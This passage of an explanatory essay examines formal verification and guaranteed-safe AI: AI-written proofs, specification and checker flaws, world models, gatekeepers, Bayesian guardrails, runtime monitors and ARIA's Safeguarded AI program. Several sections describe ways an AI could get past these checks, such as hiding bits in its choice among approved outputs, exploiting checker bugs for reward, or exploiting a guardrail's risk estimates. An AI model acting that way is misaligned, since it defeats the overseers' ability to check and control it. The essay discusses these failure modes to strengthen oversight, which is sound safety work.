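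Like translation validation, the project checked compiled instructions instead of trusting a compiler, so a compiler bug can't invalidate the proofs. A failed proof attempt may also lead to an input that breaks the program. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* lists several bugs found this way, including a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files. In another, a counter could drop too low and make a decompression program write outside its memory. A bug in an image decoder took an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory to trigger, and fuzzers mostly try much smaller inputs. Claude repaired bugs and proved the repaired versions correct, so those proofs don't cover the versions people already had installed.

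The guarantee also applies only to a program that runs as a single thread on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory, and it relies on a mathematical model of how Linux behaves. Most laptops and phones have other kinds of processors, so they run different compiled versions of these libraries. The proofs don't cover those versions, or parts of a library that the test programs never use. Anthropic also published specifications for some targets that it could not prove.

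A program that never crashes may still be useless. A decompression library that always returned an empty file could meet the specification if no assertion caught the problem. Google DeepMind aimed for more when it verified the encryption library of the messaging app Signal. AI agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean to check the reasoning behind Signal's protocol and another 5.3 million to show that the compiled code behaves as specified. Tom's Hardware reports that the agents flagged 1 percent of the codebase for people to review. This kind of specification is possible because cryptographers have precise definitions of what an encryption protocol should do.

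At least some verification work has quickly become cheaper. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that a researcher at an American university and her colleagues used an AI tool to verify the Signal protocol in half a day for less than $500. A similar project had previously taken three specialists five months.

### Taking a program out of a network

People can sometimes replace a network with a program they can verify. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark described a small demonstration with Ziming Liu. They trained a recurrent neural network, which reads its input piece by piece and keeps a memory, to add binary numbers. An automatic procedure then analyzed the trained network and produced a Python program for the same task. They put this program into Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and proved that it correctly adds any two numbers, including ones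 not in the training data.

The method of addition is the one children learn, in binary. Starting from the right, the program adds the two digits a and b and the carry c. It writes down a digit s and keeps a new carry c′, chosen so that:

> a + b + c = s + 2c′

For example, if a, b and c are all 1, the total is 3, so the program writes 1 and carries 1. One way to prove the method correct is to show that after every step k, the digits written so far, read as a number, plus the carry times 2ᵏ, equal the sum of the numbers formed by the last k digits of each input. Before the first step, both sides are zero. The next step adds (a + b) · 2ᵏ to the inputs' side. On the other side, it replaces c · 2ᵏ with (s + 2c′) · 2ᵏ, which by the equation above also adds (a + b) · 2ᵏ. The two sides therefore stay equal, however long the numbers are.

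Tegmark and Liu verified the program extracted from the network, not the network itself. The network represents its memory with rounded numbers and might make mistakes on inputs much longer than those it trained on. The extraction procedure could also have missed some oddity in the network's behavior. Neither possibility matters to someone who discards the network and runs the program. Someone who keeps using the network can check its outputs against the verified program's, but has no guarantee that the network will always be correct.

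Addition has a short definition and a short algorithm, and Tegmark calls the demonstration a toy example. He expects that most of the weights in a large language model store facts, and that researchers could separate out the much smaller part that contains algorithms and prove things about it. If he is right, the method could eventually apply to important parts of such models. But some of what these models do, like recognizing sarcasm, may have neither a short algorithm nor a definition to check one against.

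### Is it the right specification?

A perfect proof of the wrong property can be worse than no proof if people rely on it. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification but wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and always name the properties they have proved. A claim of formal verification is harder to check than a good bug report, which anyone can use to reproduce the bug, because the claim covers every case and a mistake in one definition can undermine all of it. People used to trust such claims because of peer review and the reputations of a few experts, but AI now produces far more proofs than those experts can examine.

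For example, Lean defines any number divided by zero as zero, so that every division has a result. Suppose a specification for a web server requires the total waiting time, divided by the number of requests answered, to stay below one second. A server that never answers a request would meet this specification, because the result of the division would be zero.

A specification can also be accurate but incomplete. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns bugs that violate a program's implicit rules but don't necessarily cause a crash. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) gives results for Claude Mythos 5 on 21 known bugs of this sort. The model found 11 when it reviewed the code without any information about the rules, and 20 when the researchers supplied the rule that each bug violated. When the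 model instead tried to write an informal proof that the code was correct, supplying the rules raised the number from 8 to 21.

The hint about where to look probably accounts for part of the improvement, but the results suggest that much of the difficulty is working out what the software is supposed to do. The OSS-Fuzz specifications avoided this problem because almost nobody wants a library to crash. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application.

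Kleppmann agrees that the challenge moves to the specification, but he sees this as progress because writing a specification is much quicker and easier than writing a proof. He also thinks that AI could help by translating between formal and ordinary language, and that the risk of losing some subtleties is manageable. But June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who lead the verification company Proofcraft, warn that using AI to automate specifications can give developers a false sense of security, Inc. Russia reports.

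The Galois experiment partly supports the warning. More than 60 percent of the AI-written Lean code consisted of definitions, which people would have to audit carefully. In rare cases the agent got a concept wrong and built the mistake into the code without causing an error in Lean. These mistakes took so much effort to find and fix that the project probably took longer than it would have by hand. Models have improved greatly since then, but a better prover doesn't solve this problem, because a wrong definition can still be logically consistent.

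Gaps in a specification become more dangerous if the producer is hostile. In mathematics, people can fix the theorem in advance, and then any valid proof will do. But many programs can meet the same software specification, and the producer chooses among them. A malicious producer could supply a program that provably never crashes but sends the user's passwords to a stranger.

These problems are serious, but they don't come from the failure to predict what training produces. A faulty specification misleads its users whether a person, a compiler or a neural network wrote the program. The model's reliability does matter, however, if the same model writes both the program and the specification and nobody else reads the specification.

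### Trusting the checker

Anyone who relies on a check must also trust the checker and everything it depends on. The Ethereum Foundation lists several such dependencies in an announcement of Lean proofs about SP1, a system for proving that a computer carried out a calculation correctly. They include the tools that translated the code into Lean, the theorem statements and any axioms behind them. Running a program written in Lean also requires trusting Lean's runtime, the software that executes it. Fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib exposed a memory bug in that runtime, which the proof did not cover.

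A flawed checker is more dangerous when a model can retry. If the checker accepts one faulty proof in a million and a model submits a million of them, it has about a 63 percent chance of accepting at least one. Training could increase the risk if it rewards a model for getting proofs accepted, since exploiting a bug in the checker would earn the same reward as a valid proof. Keles reports that people now discuss new Lean proofs with this possibility in mind.

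Such risks are easier to reduce for a checker than for a neural network. A checker for the proof language Metamath takes only 350 lines of Python, according to Tegmark, so a person can read all of it. Lean's kernel is larger, but programmers have written several versions in different languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. For the Riemann hypothesis, Mint reports, mathematicians used several checkers, including two with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. They also ran the checks on an exported copy that contained no executable code, in case the original files held something malicious. This work benefits everyone who later uses the same checkers, whichever model writes the proofs.

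Larger checkers are harder to trust. Linux's eBPF verifier decides whether small programs from users are safe to run inside the core of the operating system. Help Net Security reports that researchers found previously undisclosed bugs in it during the same Anthropic study of logic bugs.

Proofs about software also depend on a description of the computer. Keles points out that the Anthropic and Theorem proofs avoid trusting a compiler but rely on mathematical models of the processor and of Linux, which also need testing. A faulty memory chip can make a correct program fail. According to Inc. Russia, Will Wilson, who runs the testing company Antithesis, said his company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, then found more defects in the verified code with its own tests. Testing and proof are therefore useful together, because tests can reveal a false assumption and a proof can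 cover inputs that nobody would have thought to test.

### Outputs that have no formula

People could verify the Riemann proof and the OSS-Fuzz libraries without knowing how training had enabled Claude to write the proofs, because someone could state exactly what a correct result was. Much of what people want from AI has no such definition. Keles compares software to a car. The engine, like a database, has a well-defined job, but no mathematical formula defines a good seat or a good user interface.

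Good advice is even harder to specify. A program can check that a recommended drug dose is below a legal limit, or that a mortgage calculation is correct. But no formula determines whether the advice suits a particular patient or borrower, or whether a persuasive message is fair to its reader.

Developers can use another neural network to judge such answers, as Wadhwa and colleagues did for toxic language. But the judge will make mistakes, so q is no longer zero. Suppose it accepts every good answer and 1 percent of the bad ones. If 90 percent of a model's answers are good, about 99.9 percent of the accepted answers will be good, but if only 1 percent are good, just over half of the accepted answers will be. The reliability of an accepted answer therefore depends on the model's behavior, which someone still has to predict or measure.

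It may be possible to prove which model wrote an answer even when nobody can prove that the answer is good. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that produces cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply. The researchers tested it on a model with 400 billion weights. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 MB, and a user can check it in around 17 seconds. Producing the proofs has an overhead of about 72 times per graphics processor compared with running the model normally.

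A customer could use such a certificate to confirm that a company is running the same model that independent evaluators tested, but not that the advice in a reply is sound. This confirmation makes the evaluators' results more useful, but they are still statistical and depend on the customer's questions resembling the test questions.

Commands to a machine are easier to specify than advice, but their effects depend on the machine's surroundings. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* points out that someone can turn an AI tool into an agent by asking it, in a simple loop, for the best next action as robot commands. A checker can confirm that each command is valid and keeps the robot's arm within its permitted range. But whether the arm hits someone also depends on where people are standing and how they move, so a specification that rules out injuries needs a mathematical description of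 the room and the people in it.

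## What does guaranteed-safe AI ask its verifier to check, and where does learning come back in?

A robot's verifier needs a description of the room and the people in it. Proposals for guaranteed-safe AI call this kind of description a *world model*. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that without one, people can verify how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, but not what effects the outputs will have.

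### A guarantee relative to a world model

The formal definition has four parts:

- A *policy* π, which is the AI system. Given everything the system has observed and done so far, π gives the probability of each possible next action.
- A *world model* m. For each state of the world and each action, m gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the AI will observe.
- A *safety specification* ψ, which assigns a number from 0 to 1 to a policy and a world model, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt.
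- A *verifier* V, an algorithm that computes or estimates that number.

The system meets the definition if V's result for π and m is within a range that people have agreed to accept. This guarantees that the risk is acceptable if the world model m is right about everything that matters to the specification. So the definition also requires m to cover every relevant future effect and, where feasible, to allow for more than can really happen.

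Suppose an AI drives a cart around a warehouse at 2 meters per second, and the specification forbids the cart from touching a person while the cart is moving. In the world model, people can move in any direction at up to 2 meters per second, and braking slows the cart by 2 meters per second every second. Each command lasts a tenth of a second, and the verifier checks it before the cart follows it.

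In that time the cart travels 0.2 meters, and braking afterward would take another second and another meter. A person walking straight toward the cart covers 2.2 meters in those 1.1 seconds. So the command is safe, according to the world model, if the nearest person is more than 0.2 + 1 + 2.2 = 3.4 meters away. This calculation doesn't involve the AI's weights or its training.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by how much assurance they give.

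| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Runs tests, which are improvised at level 1, standardized at level 2 and randomly generated from a template at level 3 |
| 4–5 | Hunts for failures automatically, using only the system's responses at level 4 and its internal states too at level 5 |
| 6–7 | Searches in a way that would cover every input if it ran forever; level 7 begins where failures seem likeliest |
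| 8 | Does the same, but can also tell how much it has not yet covered |
| 9 | Proves an upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. A level 7 search that has run for a month without finding a failure might be nearly finished or barely begun, and nobody can tell which. At level 8, people can stop the search and know how much is left. Wadhwa and colleagues' search through a language model's responses had this property for a single prompt, because the unexplored probability limited what the search could have missed. For a formal proof, level 9 is enough, since people need to understand only the program that checks it. (The general definition is more lenient and also admits guarantees that hold only in the limit of unlimited computation.)

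World models and specifications have their own scales. The lowest world model, at level 1, is a trained black-box simulator. At level 4, someone has proved that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. A high score on one scale doesn't make up for a low score on another, so even a level 10 proof about the cart gives little assurance if the figure for the brakes is wrong.

### Outputs that wait for approval

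In these proposals, the verifier must approve the AI's outputs before they can affect the world. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposals, describes such a *gatekeeper* in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends them. The AI can run any computation, but it must submit both a solution and a proof that the solution meets the specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof and blocks the solution if the proof fails.

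Omohundro's example is a machine that makes DNA. A biosafety board lists safe sequences, and the gatekeeper lets the machine make only those. This check doesn't require knowing what the AI learned about biology or judging whether a new sequence is dangerous.

A blacklist would be much weaker. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no finite blacklist can block every program with a given dangerous behavior, because there are infinitely many such programs. It also shows, in a result related to Rice's theorem, that a gatekeeper that blocks every such program must refuse some harmless ones too, which may make the gatekeeper much less useful.

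An approved output could also carry a hidden message. If 1,024 designs all meet the specification, a hostile AI can send ten bits by choosing among them. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one, so that the AI can only give that answer or decline. Few engineering problems have a single solution, but a weaker requirement would limit how much information the choice can carry.

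### Translating code

One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is translating a program from C into Rust. A large language model writes the translation. The specification requires the two programs to be equivalent in every respect that matters and the new one to be free of certain kinds of security vulnerability. The world model is small, stating which inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can and cannot do.

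This is translation validation with a language model in place of the compiler, and no part of the specification or the world model has to come from machine learning.

Even in this example, equivalence can be hard to define because the two programs may be organized very differently. When Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024, researchers had solved only some simple cases. The description of the attacker can also be wrong. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware, which the proofs did not cover.

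None of this requires a theory of generalization. Dalrymple and colleagues bring up such a theory when they discuss how to get stronger bounds than ordinary tests provide. They describe adversarial tests and a better understanding of a system's mechanism, then offer "an alternative approach" based on theory. A rigorous account of how deep networks generalize might let people extrapolate from tests in a limited domain to a broader one. They do not build on this idea, and turn to world models because any empirical evaluation has to assume that the test inputs resemble the inputs in use. Guaranteed-safe AI would therefore keep all its components if generalization theory failed, though it would lose a possible alternative.

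### World models learned from data

Unlike the translator, the cart needs a figure for how well its brakes work. Engineers might measure it, or a network might learn it from driving data. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that people may be unable to write an accurate enough world model by hand for very complex surroundings, such as human users, the economy or an ecosystem, and that machine learning would then have to supply it.

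The learned model must then be accurate in the situations that the AI's own actions create, which may be unlike any in the data. Suppose all the data came from dry floors. On a wet floor the brakes are half as strong, so stopping takes two seconds and 2 meters, and the safe distance grows to 6.4 meters. The verifier still approves a command when someone is 4 meters away, and the cart may hit them. The proof is valid, but only for a cart on a dry floor. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes the general danger that an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable.

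There is a simple formula for the damage. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and someone has proved that the policy is safe for n steps according to the model, then Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that it is safe in reality with probability at least:

> (1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in 10,000, this is about 90 percent after 1,000 steps and 37 percent after 10,000, which the cart reaches in 17 minutes. These figures are pessimistic, since many wrong predictions are harmless. But to be 99 percent sure of a full day's driving on this basis, ε would have to be below about one in 86 million. By the rule of three, establishing that with 95 percent confidence would take about 258 million tests of the world model without an error, or ten months of driving. The proof therefore still depends on testing, though of the world model instead of the AI, which may be easier.

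*Conformal prediction* offers a tighter margin for error. Someone sets aside data, measures how far off the model's predictions were, and widens future predictions by enough to have covered, say, 99 percent of those errors. *Reduced-Order Models* (2026) describes such methods as the most promising way to get guarantees for learned world models. The guarantees are valid only if new cases are exchangeable with the earlier ones, which roughly means that they all come from the same source. They are therefore weakest when an unusual action puts the system in a situation the data didn't cover. The same paper discusses a recent theorem that one kind of learned model recovers the true variables behind its observations. The theorem assumes that these variables follow a bell curve and change by fixed rules with added noise, and few real environments meet those conditions.

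*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is more hopeful. It cites research in which the error of learned world models can be measured, and proposes that agents keep refining such a model and checking their behavior against it as they work. This would help considerably if the error were also known in situations the agent has not yet encountered.

### A committee of theories

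*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies what a verifier can do when nobody knows which world model is right. Its analogy is a committee of people whose theories all fit the data. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows who. Averaging the members' predictions could give too little weight to the one person who correctly predicts harm. Deferring to the most worried member would never underestimate the risk, but it might rule out almost every action.

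The compromise is to use the highest probability of harm that any sufficiently plausible theory assigns to the action. A theory's plausibility is its posterior probability, which is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability it gave to the observed data. Suppose there are three theories about a proposed action.

| Theory | Plausibility | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
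| A | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| B | 0.09 | 2% |
| C | 0.01 | 60% |

The weighted average is just under 0.9 percent. The method goes down the list and keeps each theory whose plausibility is at least a fraction α of the running total, which includes that theory. With α = 0.05, it keeps A and B but drops C, because C's plausibility of 0.01 is less than 0.05 of the total. The estimated risk is then 2 percent, the highest prediction among the remaining theories. With α = 0.005, it also keeps C, and the estimate is 60 percent.

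Bengio and colleagues proved that if α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is never dropped and the true chance of harm never exceeds the estimate. Unlike a held-out test, this guarantee doesn't require independent observations from one unchanging source. The world may change, as long as one of the theories describes how it changes.

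That last condition matters a great deal, because the theorem doesn't apply unless the true theory is on the list from the start with a prior probability above zero. If each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior, a true theory that takes 1,000 bits to write down starts at about 10⁻³⁰¹, and α has to be smaller still. The method might then have to keep a great many far-fetched theories and refuse almost everything. Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound for independent data that doesn't use α, but it holds only after enough observations, and they don't specify how many.

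The idea was tested on a game with ten possible actions and 1,024 candidate theories, in which any reward above a threshold set off an explosion that ended the game. The guardrail rarely refused an action when α was near 1, so explosions were frequent. When α was near 0 it refused almost everything, which left few explosions but little reward. At middling values it did about as well as simple averaging. Since each theory had a prior of 1 in 1,024, guaranteeing 95 percent confidence requires an α below about 0.00005, well into the overcautious range. The experiment was also a favorable case, because the true theory was always on the list and the computer could calculate every posterior probability.

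For realistic problems the calculation is intractable, so Bengio and colleagues expect to train a neural network to approximate it. They list errors in the network's risk estimates as an open problem, including the possibility that the AI proposing actions learns to exploit them. The network would have to be accurate on whatever actions a capable AI proposes. If it underestimates the risk of one, the theorem gives no guarantee, because it covers only exact probabilities.

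### Learned specifications and components

Some specifications would also come from learning. In reward learning, a model uses data such as people's choices or ratings to infer what they want. It then has to correctly judge plans an AI proposes later, not just the examples people rated. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even unlimited data from most sources wouldn't determine what people want.

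For example, a network might learn what counts as a person from warehouse videos in which everyone is standing or walking. "Avoid people" and "avoid upright moving things" fit these videos equally well, and more videos like them wouldn't distinguish the two. The verifier could prove that the cart never touches anything the network recognizes as a person, yet the cart could still run over someone lying on the floor. Such gaps are more dangerous when an AI searches hard for plans that pass the check, because it may find mistakes that would be rare in ordinary use.

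The verifier can sometimes block harmful actions without resolving the ambiguity. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories, one about when harm happens and one about when the sensors record harm. Both predict the same data as long as the sensors work, so no amount of that data can show which is right. But with a small enough α, both theories stay on the list, and the verifier can reject any action that is harmful under either one. If tampering with the sensors is harmful under the correct theory, the verifier can reject the first attempt.

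A specification can also cover a whole system without defining success for each learned component. For example, "the car does not hit anyone" is easier to make precise, even though nobody can write a formula for correctly detecting a pedestrian. To prove that the car meets this specification, the verifier needs an assumption about the detector, such as how often it misses a person 10 meters away. That figure would come from tests, so it is a held-out bound with the usual limits. If the detector does worse in fog than in the tests, the assumption is false and the proof no longer applies to the car.

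Simplified models of physical parts raise the same issue. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation fitted to data, and the hardest thing to simulate was the soft rubber hitting the ball. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* reports that modeling the rubber as three imaginary springs worked well enough for the robot to beat most people, but acknowledges that nobody had a certified limit on the error.

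### When the system or its surroundings change

A proof about a policy no longer applies once the policy is trained further. This matters for one of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples, a household robot that keeps learning as it adapts to a person's home. The developers could verify every update, or they could have a gatekeeper check each action, in which case the policy can change any number of times. The warehouse check, for instance, would work equally well after the cart's AI had been retrained. But if the *world model* keeps learning, each approval depends on the version in use at the time, and a bad update can make the gatekeeper approve actions it should refuse.

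The surroundings also change, and Dalrymple and colleagues say people should assume they will, because powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations. For example, workers who find that the cart always stops for them may start stepping in front of it. A network that had learned how workers usually walk would then make bad predictions, and a guarantee that relied on it would fail. The simple world model, in which people may move in any direction, would still hold as long as nobody moved faster than it assumes.

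### Do the defenders' replies cover the learned parts?

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives *sound overapproximation* as its main answer to the objection that no world model is perfect. This means that the model allows for everything that can really happen, and possibly for more. For example, a model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees can be right without being exact.

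The warehouse model isn't quite sound, because people can run. Assuming a top speed of 13 meters per second would be safe in any warehouse, since no human can run that fast, and it requires no learning. But it raises the safe distance from 3.4 to 15.5 meters, so the cart would hardly move in a busy warehouse. An overapproximation can be true but useless, like a vacuous generalization bound. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic of the proposals, replied in the comments that it is "risible" to claim that sound overapproximations can be informative. That is too sweeping, since engineers use them for aircraft controllers and other well-understood machines, but it is a fair worry about people and economies.

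For a learned component, someone also has to know how large the margin should be. The defense gives an example from biology. One could show that a virus can't infect humans without simulating a whole body, by checking every protein in the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells and rejecting the virus if any pair might let it in. This would also rule out some useful gene therapies, which is an acceptable loss. But if a neural network predicts how the proteins interact, the method is sound only if the network never misses a dangerous pair, even among proteins unlike any in its training data.

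Short time horizons help more. In a *black-box simplex architecture*, an advanced controller runs the system, with a simpler controller as backup. The verifier has to prove that for the next couple of steps the backup could still take over and bring the system to safety. It doesn't have to prove that the advanced controller will be safe forever. The cart works this way, with the brakes as the backup. Its world model has to be right about the next 1.1 seconds, which is far easier than predicting a whole day.

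Still, the cart makes 864,000 such checks a day, and an undetected error in the brake figure would affect all of them. The approach also needs a safe state that the backup can reach in time, such as a stopped cart. There is no such state after someone publishes a dangerous DNA sequence, because nobody can recall it.

A *runtime monitor* compares what happens with what the world model predicted, and switches to the backup if they disagree. It would catch many failures of generalization, because it needs only observations, not a theory of why the model went wrong. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a method that also estimates a learned model's errors during use and makes the safety filter correspondingly more cautious. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but thinks it would be pointless if there were really a guarantee. That is a fair criticism of the word "guaranteed", but not of the design,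 because the proof assumes the world model is accurate and the monitor checks that assumption.

Monitoring doesn't catch some errors until they cause accidents. The cart's monitor can't detect that the brakes are weak on a wet floor until the cart brakes, perhaps with someone in front of it. Engineers could make the cart test its brakes regularly, but they would have to think of that in advance. A monitor also can't detect a mistake in a learned specification by comparing predictions with observations. If the network doesn't recognize a man on the floor as a person, everything will seem to go as predicted.

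A backup protects against a bad world model only if its own safety doesn't depend on the same mistake. The warehouse backup plan does depend on it, because it relies on the brakes and uses the same wrong brake figure. Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal for self-driving cars avoids this by giving the backup system a more modest specification and its own world model with weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

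The replies therefore work best when the learned parts are few, their errors become visible early, and the system can always return to a safe state without relying on those parts. According to the defense itself, the approach suits areas with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but isn't promising for chatbots.

### ARIA's change of plan

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is a £59 million program at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, described on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. In the program's first thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) planned to demonstrate a complete gatekeeper. Machine learning had a large part in the plan. ARIA would fund one organization to fine-tune advanced models to help experts write world models, reason about them and verify safety. The same organization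 would also train controllers that the verifier could certify. Dalrymple accepted verifiers at levels 7 to 9, although level 7 falls short of the strong guarantees.

ARIA stopped selecting applicants for this machine-learning work in late 2025. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and that many of the abilities the program had meant to develop would probably arrive soon anyway. He thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be selected.

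The second thesis followed in May 2026. In it, Nora Ammann, who had taken over from Dalrymple as program director, confirms that £18 million intended for fine-tuning went to tools for mathematical modeling and proof. In *Safeguarded AI*, she says the money was moved because of the speed of AI progress. She adds that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely, so the program would concentrate on making society more resilient.

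In practice, the first application is cybersecurity. ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for AI that controls physical systems, and invited teams to verify security-critical software or to attack verified systems to find weaknesses. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure.

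This moves the program toward problems like code translation, where people can write the specification and the world model describes computers more than people. A planned test of learned world models will not take place as first conceived, but ARIA did not say that these models had failed, and the change is not evidence that they did. Energy, transport and medical devices remain on the list for later.

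Learning can also help in a way that doesn't depend on generalization. Ammann is enthusiastic about *neural certificates*, in which a network learns a function that would prove a system stable. Suppose a controller halves its error x at every step. The function V(x) = x² then proves that the error shrinks toward zero, because V(x/2) = x²/4, which is less than x² for every x except zero. For a complicated controller, a network can learn a candidate function from a sample of states, and a verifier then checks the condition for *every* state in the model. If the network generalized badly from its sample, the check fails and the search continues.

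The new plan does rely on generalization in one respect. AI agents would help write the models, specifications and proofs, and people would have to audit their work. Ammann intends the plan to work without blind trust in the agents, but says that how much they can contribute depends on how aligned and reliable they are. The thesis lists as an open question whether alignment methods will keep generalizing as AI becomes more capable, and whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

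## Did skeptics draw this inference, and was it sound?

The published arguments closest to the pessimistic one are about mathematical theory in general. The skeptics who made them reasoned that theory had contributed little to building AI, so it would probably contribute little to making AI safe. They did not single out generalization theory or discuss verifiers. The most detailed critics of formal verification did discuss verifiers, but they were pessimistic because of the size of networks and the difficulty of describing the physical world.

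### From capabilities to safety

*A Bird's Eye View of the ML Field [Pragmatic AI Safety #2]* is a 2022 guide to machine learning research for people concerned about AI safety. It says the field advances when researchers define a goal, find a way to measure it and then compete to improve their scores. A reader commented that the guide dismissed theory too quickly. The reader argued that people need theory to understand why a technique works, and that only with this understanding can they notice dangers that the benchmarks don't measure.

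One of the guide's authors replied with the clearest published version of the inference, arguing that mathematical approaches to making AI more capable had mostly not worked, which suggested that deep learning doesn't lend itself to them. The author concluded that usable theory was unlikely for safety too, and that anyone who wanted to work on it should start from "a very strong prior" that it would fail.

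Thomas Woodside, who posted the guide as ThomasW, almost certainly wrote the reply. He worked for the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, and the reply opens with a note that Hendrycks had not reviewed it. At least one of Woodside's other comments opens the same way.

The reply uses evidence about theory meant to improve AI's abilities to draw a conclusion about theory meant to make AI safe. The link between the two is the idea that deep learning is hard to analyze mathematically. The conclusion is weaker than "verification is impossible". The reply grants that theory would be far more secure than trial and error if anyone could produce it, and that someone who thinks trial and error can never ensure safety should work on theory even though success is unlikely.

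In another comment, ThomasW wrote that theory is less limited in cryptography than in deep learning. Cryptographers can prove things about an encryption algorithm, though they have to make assumptions, such as that nobody can factor large numbers efficiently, and the proof doesn't stop someone from stealing the key. This distinguishes a proof about the algorithm from the security of everything around it. But he treated deep learning as a single subject in which theory either works or doesn't, without distinguishing the training process from the network it produces.

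The reader answered that the reply conflated whether theory *can* shape machine learning systems with whether systems built that way perform best. Theory had shaped the field for decades, until automated learning produced more capable systems. On this view, the lesson is that a theoretical approach to safety may mean giving up some capability. People already accept such tradeoffs when they require companies to obey privacy rules that keep useful data out of training. The reader also argued that theory had been useful for safety, since theorists had identified some failures and attacks before anyone saw them in real systems.

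This is a good answer to the claim that theory can't work because it was outpaced, but a weaker defense of generalization theory. Theorists also tried to explain the networks that had already succeeded, and for years could offer only vacuous bounds.

In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, surveyed research on AI alignment and found little of it promising. He criticized several programs, including one at the Alignment Research Center, then led by Paul Christiano. Christiano was working on *heuristic arguments*, which are meant to explain a network's behavior formally but less rigorously than proofs. Aschenbrenner summarized this as trying to solve alignment with "galaxy-brained math proofs". He was skeptical because nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, intuition and crude tricks, and he expected alignment to be solved the same way.

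Aschenbrenner's target was closer to verification than Woodside's, because heuristic arguments can be about a particular trained network. But his evidence was about how engineers discover things that work. Even if engineers find a good network by trial and error, it can be possible to prove something about it afterward. For example, nobody derived the image classifier VGG-16 from a theory of learning, but a verifier proved all 18 of its specifications in the 2026 competition.

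A commenter raised a different objection to Aschenbrenner's comparison. Engineers who want a more capable model need to find only one change that helps, so they can try many, discard the failures and count a higher score as success. To make a model safe, they have to find everything that might go wrong, and with a sufficiently dangerous system they may not get a second attempt. Trial and error suits capabilities work much better, which is why engineers could make progress there without theory. The commenter concluded that alignment needs more mathematics, but the argument supports only the claim that proofs would be valuable, not that anyone can find them.

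Aschenbrenner supplied a better objection himself elsewhere in the same essay. He argued that slow progress on alignment was almost no evidence that alignment is intractable, because so few people had tried. He cited an estimate of 300 alignment researchers and put the number of machine learning researchers at 100,000 or more. Only some of the 300 did mathematical work on alignment, so its lack of results should count for little too. A shortage of researchers can't explain the poor record of generalization theory, because many able mathematicians have worked on it for decades. That record would have been a much stronger example for a skeptic, but neither writer used it.

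Both also wrote before *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* appeared in 2024. They weren't rejecting a proposal to have a verifier check an untrusted model's work, and they had not seen AI models write millions of lines of machine-checked proof.

### Advocates who meant a learning-theory bound

Some supporters of guarantees had treated the two tasks as one years earlier. In a 2015 forum discussion, one of them predicted that "formal verification of learning systems" would be "quite doable". When asked what the guarantee would be, the supporter said that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system would depart from what it had learned from its data on at most a fraction ε of occasions. An engineer would pick ε and δ, then work out how much data the system needed.

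This is a generalization bound, a claim about a learning process. To an engineer who verifies aircraft software, "formal verification" means a proof that covers every case, and this bound explicitly allows some failures. The data requirement is also easy to work out for a rule that makes no training errors. A rule whose true error is above ε gets n examples right with probability at most e^(−εn). Adding this up over every rule in a class H and setting the total equal to δ gives:

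> n = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, a class of 1,000 rules needs about 11,500 examples. A network with a million 32-bit weights needs about 22 billion. Even then, the network could fail on one input in 1,000, and those inputs might be the ones that matter most.

Another participant thought the supporter was overselling the framework, because it dealt only with learning from labeled examples, not learning over time. Some simple machines that people learn easily are not learnable under its standard definitions. The supporter replied that extending the framework was an open problem, and that someone should prove a limit before calling it impossible.

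Both sides of that exchange discussed guarantees only in terms of learning theory. A year later, Zhang and colleagues' experiment with random labels showed how little the standard bounds could explain. Anyone whose idea of a guarantee came from such discussions would have had good reason to give up on guarantees of *that* kind.

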